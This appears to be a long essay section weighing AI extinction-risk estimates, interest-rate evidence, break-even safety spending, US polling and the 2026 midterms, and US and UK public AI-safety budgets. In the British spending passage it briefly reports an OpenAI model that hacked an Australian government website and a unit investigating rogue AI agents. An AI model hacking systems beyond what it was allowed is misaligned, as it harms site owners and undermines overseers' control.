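The same survey found that many AI experts are highly skilled in machine learning but have had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety. The sceptics' lack of exposure could be a result of their scepticism rather than its cause, because people rarely study arguments they find silly.

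### Estimates of the danger

In autumn 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). It asked some of them how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that their median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. Other researchers answered a narrower question, how likely the same outcome was to result from humans' inability to control AI, and their median answer was 10%.

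Those medians are the wrong way round, because extinction from losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances of any kind. Different people answered the two questions, but the gap suggests that small changes in wording can double these estimates.

About 68% of the researchers thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

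By December 2024 the median answer to the general question had risen to 10%, and the mean was 18.3%, according to Portfolio. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the researchers answered 1% or less and a quarter answered 25% or more. He thinks there is little point in deferring to a field that disagrees this much.

Only about 10% of the people AI Impacts invited in 2024 responded, and worried researchers may have been keener to take part. The Harvard event is an extreme example of this bias. Before it began, the audience answered nearly the same question with a mean of 50.5%, but people who go to an event about AI risk are a much more selected group than researchers who answer an email.

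To get more careful estimates, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for experts and superforecasters from June to October 2022, described in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Astral Codex Ten's *the extinction tournament* explains that the two groups worked in teams, with cash prizes for accuracy, and that the organisers hoped discussion would bring their estimates together, but for most of the risks it didn't. The median expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

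The AI Impacts surveys and the tournament all took place before 2025. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the institute asked a new panel of experts in May and June 2026 about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the people alive within five years. The experts answered separately for a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks.

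| Median expert's probability of the catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These figures are the best current support for the view that the danger is small, and they show how much the two sceptical claims depend on each other. By the panel's medians, an expert who stops believing in slow progress should raise her estimate for 2050 fivefold. The median expert attributes about two-thirds of all global catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow.

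People who think a global catastrophe is unlikely can still expect serious harm. The median superforecaster in the 2026 panel gave a 70% chance that, by 2050, an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave 62%.

Some people give much higher figures for catastrophe. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, said in September that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade did not seem unreasonable, but added that nobody knows how to estimate it (International Business Times, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reports a similar estimate from a safety researcher at Anthropic. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more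 than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems.

Low estimates may also assume that governments will act. In the 2026 panel, the median forecaster gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI release on safety grounds by 2030. Some panellists thought that smaller disasters would lead to protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. As one reader of Hanania's article pointed out, if a forecaster says 1% because she expects strict regulation, her estimate doesn't show that regulation is unnecessary.

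### How earlier forecasts turned out

The superforecasters of 2022 gave low estimates of danger and also expected slow progress in AI, and they were wrong about the progress. According to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, they had given an average probability of 9.7% to the AI advances that the tournament asked about and that later happened, while experts had given them 24.6%.

This comparison is a little unfair to both groups because it leaves out advances that didn't happen. Someone who gives each of ten events a 10% chance and sees one occur has forecast well, but looks wrong if we count only that one. Still, the experts were less wrong than the superforecasters, and they were also more worried.

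AI researchers' median forecast date for machines that can do every task has moved 19 years closer since 2016. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the Forecasting Research Institute says that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

These forecasts don't test anyone's estimate of the danger. No AI catastrophe has happened, which we should expect whether the chance per decade is 0.1% or 10%. A sceptic can also point out that AI has improved much faster than she expected and humanity has survived so far. The forecasts are a reason to distrust a low estimate that depends on slow progress, but not LeCun's claim that intelligent machines needn't want to dominate anyone.

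### What interest rates can reveal

An investor who expects AI to transform the world should probably manage her money differently. In January 2023 the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish proposed a test based on this idea, using real interest rates (rates adjusted for inflation).

Suppose someone expects AI to make her ten times richer by 2036. An extra dollar would be worth very little to her then, so she would rather spend it now than save it, or even borrow against her future income. If she instead expects AI to kill everyone before 2036, she would also rather spend the dollar now, because she wouldn't be alive to enjoy it later. If many people held either belief, they would save less and borrow more, and real interest rates would rise.

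Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, express this with a standard formula:

*r* = *ρ* + *g*/*σ*.

Here *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is the rate at which people discount later well-being, *g* is the growth of consumption, and *σ* measures how willing people are to shift consumption between years. If *ρ* is 1% and *σ* is 1, then 1% growth gives a real rate of 2%. Growth of 30% a year, the paper's definition of the effect of well-behaved transformative AI, gives 31%. A chance of extinction raises *ρ*, because people care less about years they may not live to see.

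In data from inflation-protected bonds and professional forecasts across dozens of countries, real interest rates rose by about half a percentage point on average when forecasters raised their expectations of long-run growth by one point. But changes in expected growth explain at most a tenth of the changes in real rates.

The evidence linking how long people expect to live with how much they save and study comes mainly from studies of individuals. After a new AIDS treatment reached parts of Malawi, people there could expect to live longer, and they saved more. Americans who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Evidence about whole countries is much more limited. In the 1980s, rich countries whose citizens thought nuclear war more likely tended to save less, but that comparison covers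 only 19 countries.

In January 2023, Chow and his co-authors concluded from low real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly wrong. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) also treats interest rates as evidence of what investors believe. Chow and his co-authors have kept revising their paper, now called *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* (2025). Rates still haven't risen in the way their theory would predict if investors expected explosive growth. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (31 March 2026), Halperin discussed why interest rates didn't yet reflect Silicon Valley's expectations.

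*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examined 30 major AI model releases between November 2022 and December 2025 and found that US government bond yields fell around them. The average fall was more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and yields stayed lower for about six weeks. Most of the fall came around the 17 releases after which forecasters on Metaculus expected general AI sooner. The result is fairly solid for the three weeks on either side of a release, but weaker over longer periods.

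If investors ignored the possibility of transformative AI, bond prices shouldn't react like this, but the simplest explanation of the reaction is odd. In Andrews and Farboodi's basic model, the fall in yields could mean that each AI release lowered investors' estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, either extinction or limitless wealth, by about 0.1 percentage points. The total over 30 releases is 2.9 points. Investors would therefore have had to start in 2022 with an estimate of at least 2.9% a year, or about a quarter per decade, and to have lowered it after nearly every release. Andrews and Farboodi consider the assumptions of their basic model implausible and suggest other explanations.

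Several of these explanations would also make interest rates a poor guide to beliefs about AI:

- AI might enrich people who own shares while making the people who buy safe bonds poorer. In a model by the economist Caleb Maresca, which Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) summarises, growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. His earlier *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) has people racing to build up wealth before transformative AI arrives, which pushes rates up.
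- Rich people save more of their income than others do. If they expect most of the gains from AI, they may have more to lend.
- Faster growth would improve the American government's finances, so investors might accept a lower rate for lending to it.
- People who are unsure whether AI will make them rich or cost them their jobs may save more as a precaution.

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) adds that people would soon have enough if economic growth from AI only gave them more of what they already buy. But if AI also gave them things no one can buy today, such as a cure for ageing, a dollar could be worth more in 2036 than it is now, and people would want to save for the future.

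That objection doesn't apply to extinction, because people who have died can't use new products. Expecting extinction should therefore raise interest rates even if expecting growth doesn't. However, nobody can collect on a correct bet that the world will end, so a fund that bet on rising rates would profit only if other investors came to share its fears before then.

Even in a perfect market, real interest rates would reveal only large fears of extinction, because in the formula a chance of extinction raises the real rate by about its yearly probability.

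| Chance of extinction over the next ten years | Rise in the ten-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 50% | About 7 percentage points |
| 10% | 1.1 points |
| 1% | 0.1 points |
| 0.1% | 0.01 points |

Low rates are therefore decent evidence that investors don't expect a 50% chance of doom. The effect of Hinton's 10% would be hard to separate from other things that move rates by a point, and the effect of a 0.1% chance would be too small to detect. Rates therefore support the sceptic only if the dangers too small to show up in them are also too small to be worth paying to reduce.

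### How small is small enough?

Suppose a government spends $100 per person every year for ten years on AI safety, and this removes a tenth of whatever risk there is. Each person pays $1,000 in total. If *p* is her chance of dying in an AI catastrophe during the decade, the programme lowers it by 0.1*p*. At a value of $10 million per statistical life, that is worth $1 million × *p* to her. The programme just covers its cost when

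$1 million × *p* = $1,000, which means *p* = 0.1%.

So the programme is worthwhile if her risk is more than one in 1,000 over ten years. The next table compares this threshold with the section's earlier estimates, spreading each evenly over its period. The surveyed researchers' estimates mostly had no time limit, so the table assumes a century.

| Estimate | Chance per decade |
|---|---|
| 2026 experts, rapid progress (5% by 2050) | 2% |
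| Median AI researcher in 2024 (10%) | 1% |
| 2026 experts, slow progress (1% by 2050) | 0.4% |
| Least worried quarter of AI researchers in 2024 (1% or less) | 0.1% or less |
| Superforecasters in 2022 (0.38% by 2100) | 0.05% |

Some of these figures overstate a person's own risk. The 2026 experts were estimating the chance of a catastrophe that might kill only a little over 10% of people, so an individual's chance of dying could be close to a tenth of their estimate. For slow progress, that would be 0.04% instead of 0.4%. The researchers' answers also include outcomes in which humans lose power but survive.

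Someone who accepts the superforecasters' estimate, or the lower reading of the slow-progress estimate, can therefore reasonably reject the $100 programme. Rejecting it is probably unreasonable for someone who accepts the median researcher's estimate, unless they think the money would achieve much less than assumed.

A late date helps the sceptic, but only moderately. If the whole danger lies 30 years away, the break-even risk rises from 0.1% to about 0.4%, at a 3% discount rate and allowing for people who will have died of other causes by then. A better argument for waiting is that nobody knows how to make a system safe before anyone has designed it. But the sceptic can rely on that only if she is confident about the date, and the forecasters who expected slow progress have a poor record.

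The assumption that spending removes a tenth of the risk matters even more. Shulman and Thornley's AI measures are a useful comparison because they would cost about $3 per American per year.

| Cost per person, every year for ten years | Break-even risk if it removes a tenth | If it removes a hundredth | If it removes a thousandth |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| $3 | 0.003% | 0.03% | 0.3% |

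Under Jones's baseline guess about how effective spending is, with the units corrected, spending nothing is best unless the risk exceeds about 2.4%, which is higher than every estimate in the earlier table. A person could therefore defend very low spending without being especially optimistic about AI, if she were pessimistic enough about how much spending would reduce the risk.

If the first few dollars would be reasonably well spent, though, only a very low risk justifies refusing to spend them. A government can reasonably refuse to pay $3 per person for a programme that removes a hundredth of the risk only if the risk is below about 0.03% per decade, or one in 3,300. Shulman and Thornley's more cautious assumptions, which include a lower value of life and heavier discounting, would raise this threshold to about 0.2%, or one in 500. LeCun's "effectively zero" may well be below both thresholds.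 An estimate of 1% per decade may sound low compared with Hinton's, but it is still at least five times too high to justify refusing the $3.

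## Whether voters think AI endangers them, and what they would give up

A safety programme that costs $3 a year can be a very good purchase for a voter who would never think of asking for it. To ask for it, she would have to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe, that this could happen while she is alive, and that she could be one of the victims. She would also have to want it more than most other things she wants from her government. In American polls, nearly half the public worries about the catastrophe, but very few people treat it as a priority. (Americans are only about 4% of the people in danger, and voters elsewhere may think differently.)

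### Could AI end the human race?

YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 American citizens between 31 March and 2 April 2026 how concerned they were that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". Of these, 18% were very concerned, 27% were somewhat concerned, 38% were not very concerned or not concerned at all, and 18% weren't sure. YouGov drew its respondents from an opt-in panel and weighted them to match the adult population. The margin of error was about four points.

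People had answered in almost the same way three years earlier. In April 2023, 46% of 20,810 adults told YouGov that they were concerned. The share was only 36% at the end of 2024, as MarketingProfs reports, and then YouGov recorded a rise during 2025. Over the whole period AI improved a great deal and many forecasters moved their dates closer, but public concern ended up where it had started. (The 2026 poll came too early to show any reaction to METR's report on Anthropic.)

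The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll on how likely voters think human extinction from AI is, rather than how much they worry about it. Of 3,008 registered voters surveyed between 29 May and 3 June 2026, 27% said that humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. The median AI researcher gives a 10% chance of extinction or something similarly bad, which few people would call likely. If these voters meant what they said, over a quarter of the electorate is more pessimistic than the typical AI researcher.

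Some of them may not have meant it. In YouGov's 2026 poll, 54% said AI was already more intelligent than people or likely to become so. But in a Yahoo/YouGov poll of 1,770 adults in October 2025, 61% thought it likely that AI would keep improving but never surpass human intelligence, according to Android Central. The two shares add up to more than 100%, so some people would probably have agreed with both statements.

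Small changes in the wording of the question about catastrophe also affect the answers. In another poll, 41% told YouGov they were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. Slightly more were concerned about AI alone, even though the broader question includes AI, but the gap is small enough to be chance. EIN Presswire's *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the 2026 U.S. Elections* (2026) reports that 77% were concerned when asked whether AI could pose a risk to humanity.

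Most people have probably not thought about AI and extinction for very long, so their answers depend on how a pollster words the question. The polls are good evidence that many Americans don't dismiss the risk, but poor evidence for any particular percentage.

### Soon, or some day?

YouGov's question about whether people worry that AI will end the human race doesn't mention a date, so someone who worries might be thinking of 2035 or of 2500. In 2023, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked about timing and estimated that 9% of American adults expected AI to cause extinction within ten years, and that more expected it within 50. It also estimated that 72% worried little or not at all about AI's negative effects in their daily lives.

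Those answers are three years old, but YouGov's 2026 poll shows how quickly people now expect AI to improve. YouGov asked how AI compares with professionals at 22 kinds of work, and how it will compare in ten years. Each person rated 15 of the 22, chosen at random. The table gives the share who thought AI was, or would be, better than people.

| Kind of work | Better than people now | Better in ten years |
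|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 47% | 45% |
| Creating software | 34% | 37% |
| Scientific research | 26% | 28% |
| Diagnosing medical conditions | 22% | 31% |
| Driving cars | 14% | 22% |
| Performing surgery | 14% | 21% |
| Running a business | 12% | 14% |

The AI Futures Project expects AI to become better than the best human AI researchers during 2027. Only 28% of the public expects AI to be better than professionals at scientific research by 2036, and nearly as many think it already is. Long lists of questions can lead people to answer carelessly, and the fall in the figure for translation is surely noise. But if people expected AI to change enormously within ten years, these figures would have moved by more than a few points.

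This makes American spending a poor test of whether societies neglect catastrophe because its victims are not yet born. Some AI engineers now think a catastrophe could come sooner, but most of the American public doesn't seem to have accepted the shorter timeline.

### Other people's problem

YouGov's question about the human race doesn't make respondents consider that they themselves would die if AI killed everyone next year. The best available evidence on whether people think AI's dangers apply to them comes from questions about its more ordinary effects.

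In YouGov's poll, 61% thought AI would affect society a lot, but only 19% thought it would affect their own lives a lot. Similarly, 46% expected the effects on society to be negative, compared with 28% for their own lives. The pattern was similar for work, where 64% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country. Among employed people, 41% expected it to reduce jobs in their own industry, and 36% were concerned about losing their own job, hours or pay. In a Fox News poll, voters said by 56% to 21% that AI hurts job creation. They split 30% to 26% on its effect on their personal lives, and 43% said it made no difference.

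This gap may be sensible for jobs. If AI eliminated a tenth of all jobs, nine workers in ten would be right to think theirs was safe. The same reasoning doesn't apply to extinction, which would kill everyone.

Yet some people who expect extinction don't seem to count it as something that will happen to them. If 27% think AI is likely to wipe out humanity and only 19% think it will affect their own lives a lot, then at least 8% believe the first without believing the second. These people may expect extinction after their own deaths, or they may simply not have connected the two questions. (The figures come from different polls, one of registered voters and one of citizens, so the 8% is only a rough minimum.)

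*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) examines why warnings about extinction have not moved people to act. It suggests that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and see nothing about themselves in the story. In its message test of 1,063 people, existential risk was the worst-performing theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children did best. The message tests MacAskill cited had similar results.

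The success of messages about children is hard to interpret because it could come from concern for living people or for future ones. A parent may be thinking of a six-year-old son, or of the world the son's future children will inherit. Either way, it suggests that voters are less selfish than the people in Jones's and Bostrom's models.

### A low priority

In The Argument's poll, 6% of voters put AI among their two most important issues. The more surprising figure is that 25% of voters thought extinction was likely and did not put AI in their top two. That leaves about 2% who did both. So of the voters who expected AI to wipe out humanity, about 7% made it a top issue, compared with 5% or 6% of everyone else. (Because the published figures are rounded, the 7% could really be anything from 4% to 11%.)

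Expecting extinction therefore seems to make voters barely more likely to treat AI as a priority. They may think extinction is a long way off, doubt that their vote can do anything about it, or not quite mean what they say. The poll can't distinguish between these explanations.

Every month, Gallup asks people to name, in their own words, the most important problem facing the country, then sorts the replies into categories. In July 2026, Gallup (2026) interviewed a random sample of 1,200 adults by telephone, and fewer than 0.5% named the advancement of computers or technology. The figure never rose above 1% from March to September, according to Gallup's *Most Important Problem*. In September, 30% named the government or poor leadership, 13% the cost of living and 10% immigration.

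This may slightly understate concern about AI, since Gallup would presumably count fear of losing a job to AI under unemployment. More importantly, the question is a bad measure of what people think might kill them. Fewer than 0.5% of Americans named cancer, diseases or viruses in September, though Americans surely mind dying of cancer and want the government to pay for research. People may not name a danger because they think somebody is already dealing with it.

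Far more people say they are worried about AI when a pollster asks about it than when they have to raise it themselves. Pew Research Center's *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public's Economic Ratings Turn More Negative* (2026) reports a survey of 5,062 adults from 28 September to 4 October. Half were very concerned about AI's role in the economy, and 48% about people being unable to find work. But 74% were very concerned about the price of petrol and energy, and 73% about the price of food and consumer goods.

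### Support without a price

Large majorities want governments to do more about AI. In YouGov's poll, 75% wanted more regulation and 4% wanted less. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,320 people in June and July from a panel recruited by random sampling, and 68% said the government had done too little.

Much of this support must come from worries other than extinction. In YouGov's poll, 75% wanted more regulation but only 45% were concerned about the end of the human race, so at least 30% wanted regulation for some other reason. Respondents were more likely to be very concerned about deepfakes (63%), privacy (54%) and jobs (45%) than about extinction (18%). In the Annenberg survey, 69% expected AI to harm privacy over the next ten years and 61% expected the same for children's safety online. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability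 Crisis* (2026) reports that 79% of the public worried that the government had no plan for the displacement of whole industries.

A law about deepfakes would satisfy many of these people and do nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, asked specifically about the most advanced systems. On 10 and 11 June 2026 it made 1,007 likely voters choose between pairs of policies, and AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) gives these results:

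| Choice offered | Chose the first | Chose the second | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Mandatory standards or a ban on more powerful AI | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |

The 63% and 21% figures are consistent, although someone could quote the first to show that the public supports a ban or the second to show the opposite. Most voters like standards best but would take a ban over nothing. However, the options don't include any trade-offs, so respondents could choose the strictest one without giving up anything.

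The prices given earlier, such as the percentages of income that Jones calculates, are based on the value that policymakers place on a life, and voters weren't asked for them. One way to measure what voters would pay is to show them pairs of plans that differ in several features, including a tax, and record which they choose. Suppose that adding $100 a year to a plan's tax makes people five percentage points less likely to choose it, and that halving the risk of catastrophe makes them ten points more likely to. Halving the risk is then worth about $200 a year to them.

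*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses paired choices of this kind to study AI regulation in workplaces, policing and warfare. The proposals differ in whether they aim at safety or innovation, whether governments or companies do the regulating, and whether the rules are national or international. Choosing safety over innovation involves some sacrifice, but the proposals specify no tax or delay, so the choices can't be used to estimate how much money or time people would give up.

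A similar experiment could test the explanation about future generations directly. Half the respondents would read that a catastrophe threatens people alive today, and the other half that it threatens the same number of people born after 2150. If the first group would pay much more to prevent it, that would be strong evidence that willingness to pay depends on who the victims are. Experiments like this are hard to find for AI, and so are surveys that measure how much people would pay for AI safety.

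Asteroid defence is the closest comparison. Few Americans oppose it, yet the country spends little on it by Chevalier's estimate, which suggests that a policy can have wide support even if voters would pay little for it. This is weak evidence, because Congress set the spending and nobody asked voters how much they would have paid.

Voters may not need to pay much. The AI measures in Shulman and Thornley's package would cost an American $3 a year, and most of the 45% who are concerned about extinction would plausibly agree to that. They would have to give up far more for a long delay. In Annenberg's survey in February and March, 57% expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research and only 16% expected a negative one, so many voters would see a delay as putting off treatments they might need.

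### The old and the young

Bostrom's calculations imply that if people think only of themselves, the old should want AI sooner than the young. Poll results are partly consistent with this.

| | Under 30 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov) | 43% | 44% |
| Expect AI's effect on the country to be negative (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 47% | 30% |
| Expect a positive effect on medical research (Annenberg) | 43% | 63% |
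| Say the government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg) | 74% | 70% |

Older Americans are more hopeful about AI than younger Americans, especially about medicine. But they are just as concerned about extinction and about as likely to want more regulation. Perhaps they don't think of regulation as delaying their treatment, or perhaps they are thinking about their grandchildren. Each age group contains only 200 to 300 people, so differences of a few points aren't meaningful.

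Young people aren't more worried about extinction than older people, even though they have the most years to lose. If people weighed their own stake the way the models assume, concern should fall with age.

### The November 2026 elections

Elections are in one way better evidence than polls, because people who choose a candidate for her views on AI may also have to accept her positions on taxes and immigration. In March 2026, GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* quoted Noah Daponte-Smith, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, who expected AI to be "background music" in the American midterms. He thought it would make people more anxious about electricity bills and jobs without dominating the campaign.

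He seems to have been right. Voters in the exit polls, asked to choose their most important issue from a list, put the economy first and the state of democracy second, according to CBS News (2026). Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that most of the roughly 80,000 people in the AP Voter Poll also named one of those two. They did so even though groups for and against AI regulation had spent heavily, with a combined total of roughly $60 million in a single Democratic primary in Manhattan, according to EIN Presswire.

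Voters cared more about data centres, the buildings full of computers that AI runs on. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that more than half of voters called them a major factor, and that big majorities opposed building one in their community. About nine in ten voters called government corruption a major factor, so being called one isn't a very demanding test. Sherrod Brown in Ohio and Gina Hinojosa in Texas made data centres a central part of their campaigns, and both won.

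Local measures to restrict data centres also did well. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes them in *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) as the closest AI came to being directly on the ballot. It cautions that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio, and that they ranged from outright bans to zoning and approval rules.

These votes seem to be a reaction to local concerns rather than to the danger of extinction. CBS News's earlier polling suggests that people were worried about the environment and local resources. Between the winter and summer rounds of Annenberg's survey, four months apart, opposition to new local data centres rose from 49% to 61%, while the share who expected AI to be bad for the country went from 42% to 39%, a change small enough to be chance. Views of AI still matter somewhat, since voters who think it will do more harm than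 good are also more likely to oppose a data centre nearby.

The votes do show that people will sometimes give something up to restrict AI. In the same CBS polling, more people thought a data centre would help local tax revenue than thought it would hurt it, so a town that refuses one may expect to lose money. But its residents also avoid the noise, the water use and perhaps higher electricity bills, so they may reasonably think they are better off without it. The company can then build in the next county, which leaves the risk of catastrophe about the same.

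AI may not stay a minor issue for voters. It ranked 29th of 39 issues in a poll that Gizmodo describes, but had gained more importance over the previous year than any other. Lakshya Jain, who runs The Argument's polling, compares it to abortion. Overturning *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights, was unpopular in advance, but polls didn't show how badly it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court did it. Opinion on AI could change just as quickly after a disaster that killed thousands of people. But if the first disaster would kill everybody, voters would have to act before any disaster had happened.

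## What is spent on reducing the risk

The US government's main office for testing advanced AI has a budget of about $10 million a year. Shulman and Thornley's measures for AI safety and governance would cost up to $1 billion a year. Jones's lower figure for what a selfish population should pay is 1% of American GDP, or about $300 billion a year. Companies and private donors also pay for safety work, but their spending is much harder to establish.

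### The American office

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, is part of NIST, the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. It received $10 million in the 2026 financial year, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), by NIST's budget director and a colleague, gives $11 million. Congress told NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement of all kinds, and Federal Budget IQ quotes wording that lets "up to" $10 million of this go to CAISI. Counting all of NIST's AI work as safety spending therefore gives a figure at least five times as high as counting only CAISI.

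The White House has asked Congress to raise CAISI's budget to $28 million in 2027, but not all of it would go to safety. Gates and Szakal explain that the money would pay for testing commercial systems for cyber, chemical and biological dangers and for studying Chinese models, as well as for speeding up innovation and getting other countries to adopt American AI.

The increase is not yet law. Education Week's *Senate GOP Proposes Steady Education Funding, Setting Up Budget Showdown* (2026) reports that federal spending stays at last year's levels until 11 December, and that many Democrats want to postpone the final decisions until they take control of Congress in the new year. A separate bill from Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, would give CAISI $20 million a year. Obernolte thinks it needs closer to $100 million. He proposed that amount in an amendment but withdrew it because nobody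 could yet say exactly what CAISI would need.

### Britain's larger institute

Britain's AI Security Institute does similar work with much more money. In October 2025 its parent department, DSIT (2025), planned to give it £66 million that financial year and then £60 million a year until 2030, enough to "maintain current operations". At 2% annual inflation, the final year's budget would buy about 16% less than the first year's. The Met Office, Britain's weather service, gets more than five times as much as the institute.

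A year later, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for the institute, a 50% increase on the £240 million planned for the four years to 2030. The announcement doesn't give a period for the extra money. If the institute spreads it over three years, it will have about £100 million a year, or $130 million at about $1.30 to the pound, which is about 12 times CAISI's budget.

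The institute is only one part of a package for "AI security" that the trade body techUK puts at more than £415 million in techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026). Most of the rest has little to do with making AI safe:

- £165 million is for biosecurity, including a laboratory that will use AI to detect dangerous pathogens.
- £130 million is for two programmes that will use AI to strengthen computer systems against attack.

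Both would be worth having even if AI were harmless, because natural pandemics and human hackers would still exist. The £40 million National Agentic Security Unit is a better candidate for spending on AI risk, because it will investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). On a strict count, about £160 million of the new money is for reducing the danger from AI.

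OpenAI and Anthropic will also give the biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models. Supplying the credits probably costs the companies much less than their stated value, so counting them as cash would overstate the total spent.

The explanation about future generations predicts that spending will rise as the danger comes to threaten living voters. Britain's spending did rise by a lot, but new forecasts don't seem to have been the main reason. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* connects the increase to recent security incidents involving models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including an OpenAI model that hacked an Australian government website. In the United States, CAISI's budget stayed the same for three years while many forecasters moved their dates closer.

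### Does the United States spend $1–2 billion a year?

People discussing Jones's work have put American spending on AI safety at roughly $1–2 billion a year, without a breakdown. This is almost certainly too high as an estimate of government spending. NIST spends about $55 million on all its AI research. Shulman and Thornley mention another $20 million in safety grants from the National Science Foundation, announced in 2023. Even if the foundation spent all $20 million every year, the two would total $75 million. Other agencies may fund related research, but they would have to spend over 12 times that amount for the total to reach $1 billion.

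The estimate could still be right if it includes spending by companies and donors. A billion dollars would pay for 1,000 people at $1 million each, including computing costs, and the leading companies together could plausibly have that many people working on safety.

Outsiders can't check how much AI companies spend on safety, because the companies don't publish safety budgets that follow a common definition. A definition would be hard to agree on. Training a chatbot to follow instructions reliably, for example, makes the product easier to sell and is also a kind of alignment research, so an accountant could count all of the cost as safety spending or none of it.

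The UK's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, an international fund for alignment research. The fund has over £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The institute also lists more than £15 million of grants as part of its own work, so adding the fund to the institute's budget may count some of the money twice.

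| What is counted as safety | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | $10–11 million | 2026 |
| All AI research and measurement at NIST | At least $55 million | 2026 |
| AI Security Institute, original plan | £60 million | Each year from 2026 to 2030 |
| Extra money for the AI Security Institute | £120 million | Unspecified |
| Britain's whole AI security package | More than £415 million | Unspecified |
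| Alignment Project | More than £27 million | Unspecified |
| Unsourced estimate for the United States | $1–2 billion | Each year |

The European Union's AI Office is another borderline case. It enforces the EU's AI Act, so its staff deal with matters such as copyright as well as catastrophic risk. Counting its whole budget would therefore overstate what Europe spends on reducing catastrophic risk.

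CAISI and the British institute, under its original plan, together cost about $90 million a year. Adding the upper estimate for the United States brings the total to a little over $2 billion. The higher figure is more than 20 times the lower one, and nearly all of the difference comes from uncertainty about what companies and donors spend.

### Compared with the spending on AI itself

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 77% from the year before, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. The total is probably higher now, because in July Amazon raised its plan to about $220 billion, as Fortune reported in *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year*, and Alphabet raised its plan to between $195 billion and $205 billion.

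At that rate, the four companies spend about $83 million an hour. They would spend the equivalent of the two public institutes' combined annual budgets in a little over an hour, and $2 billion in a day.

This comparison doesn't show how much safety spending would be enough. The companies expect to earn their money back, and some of their data centres run online shops or store people's photographs. There is also no reason to set the safety budget as a fixed percentage of the construction budget, just as a town wouldn't base the height of its flood wall on the price of new houses. Data centres can also be useful for safety research. If the companies used 1% of their new computing for it, that would be worth about $7 billion, more than all the safety spending figures here combined.

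The Pentagon's 2027 request includes $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure (MeriTalk, *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*). That is over 1,600 times the $28 million requested for CAISI. In July the government also pledged $5 billion for AI in scientific research (Kovac 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). Congress may not approve all of this, but the White House clearly doesn't think AI is too speculative to spend large sums on.

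### Two benchmarks that differ by a factor of 300

Whether spending is proportionate depends enormously on the benchmark.

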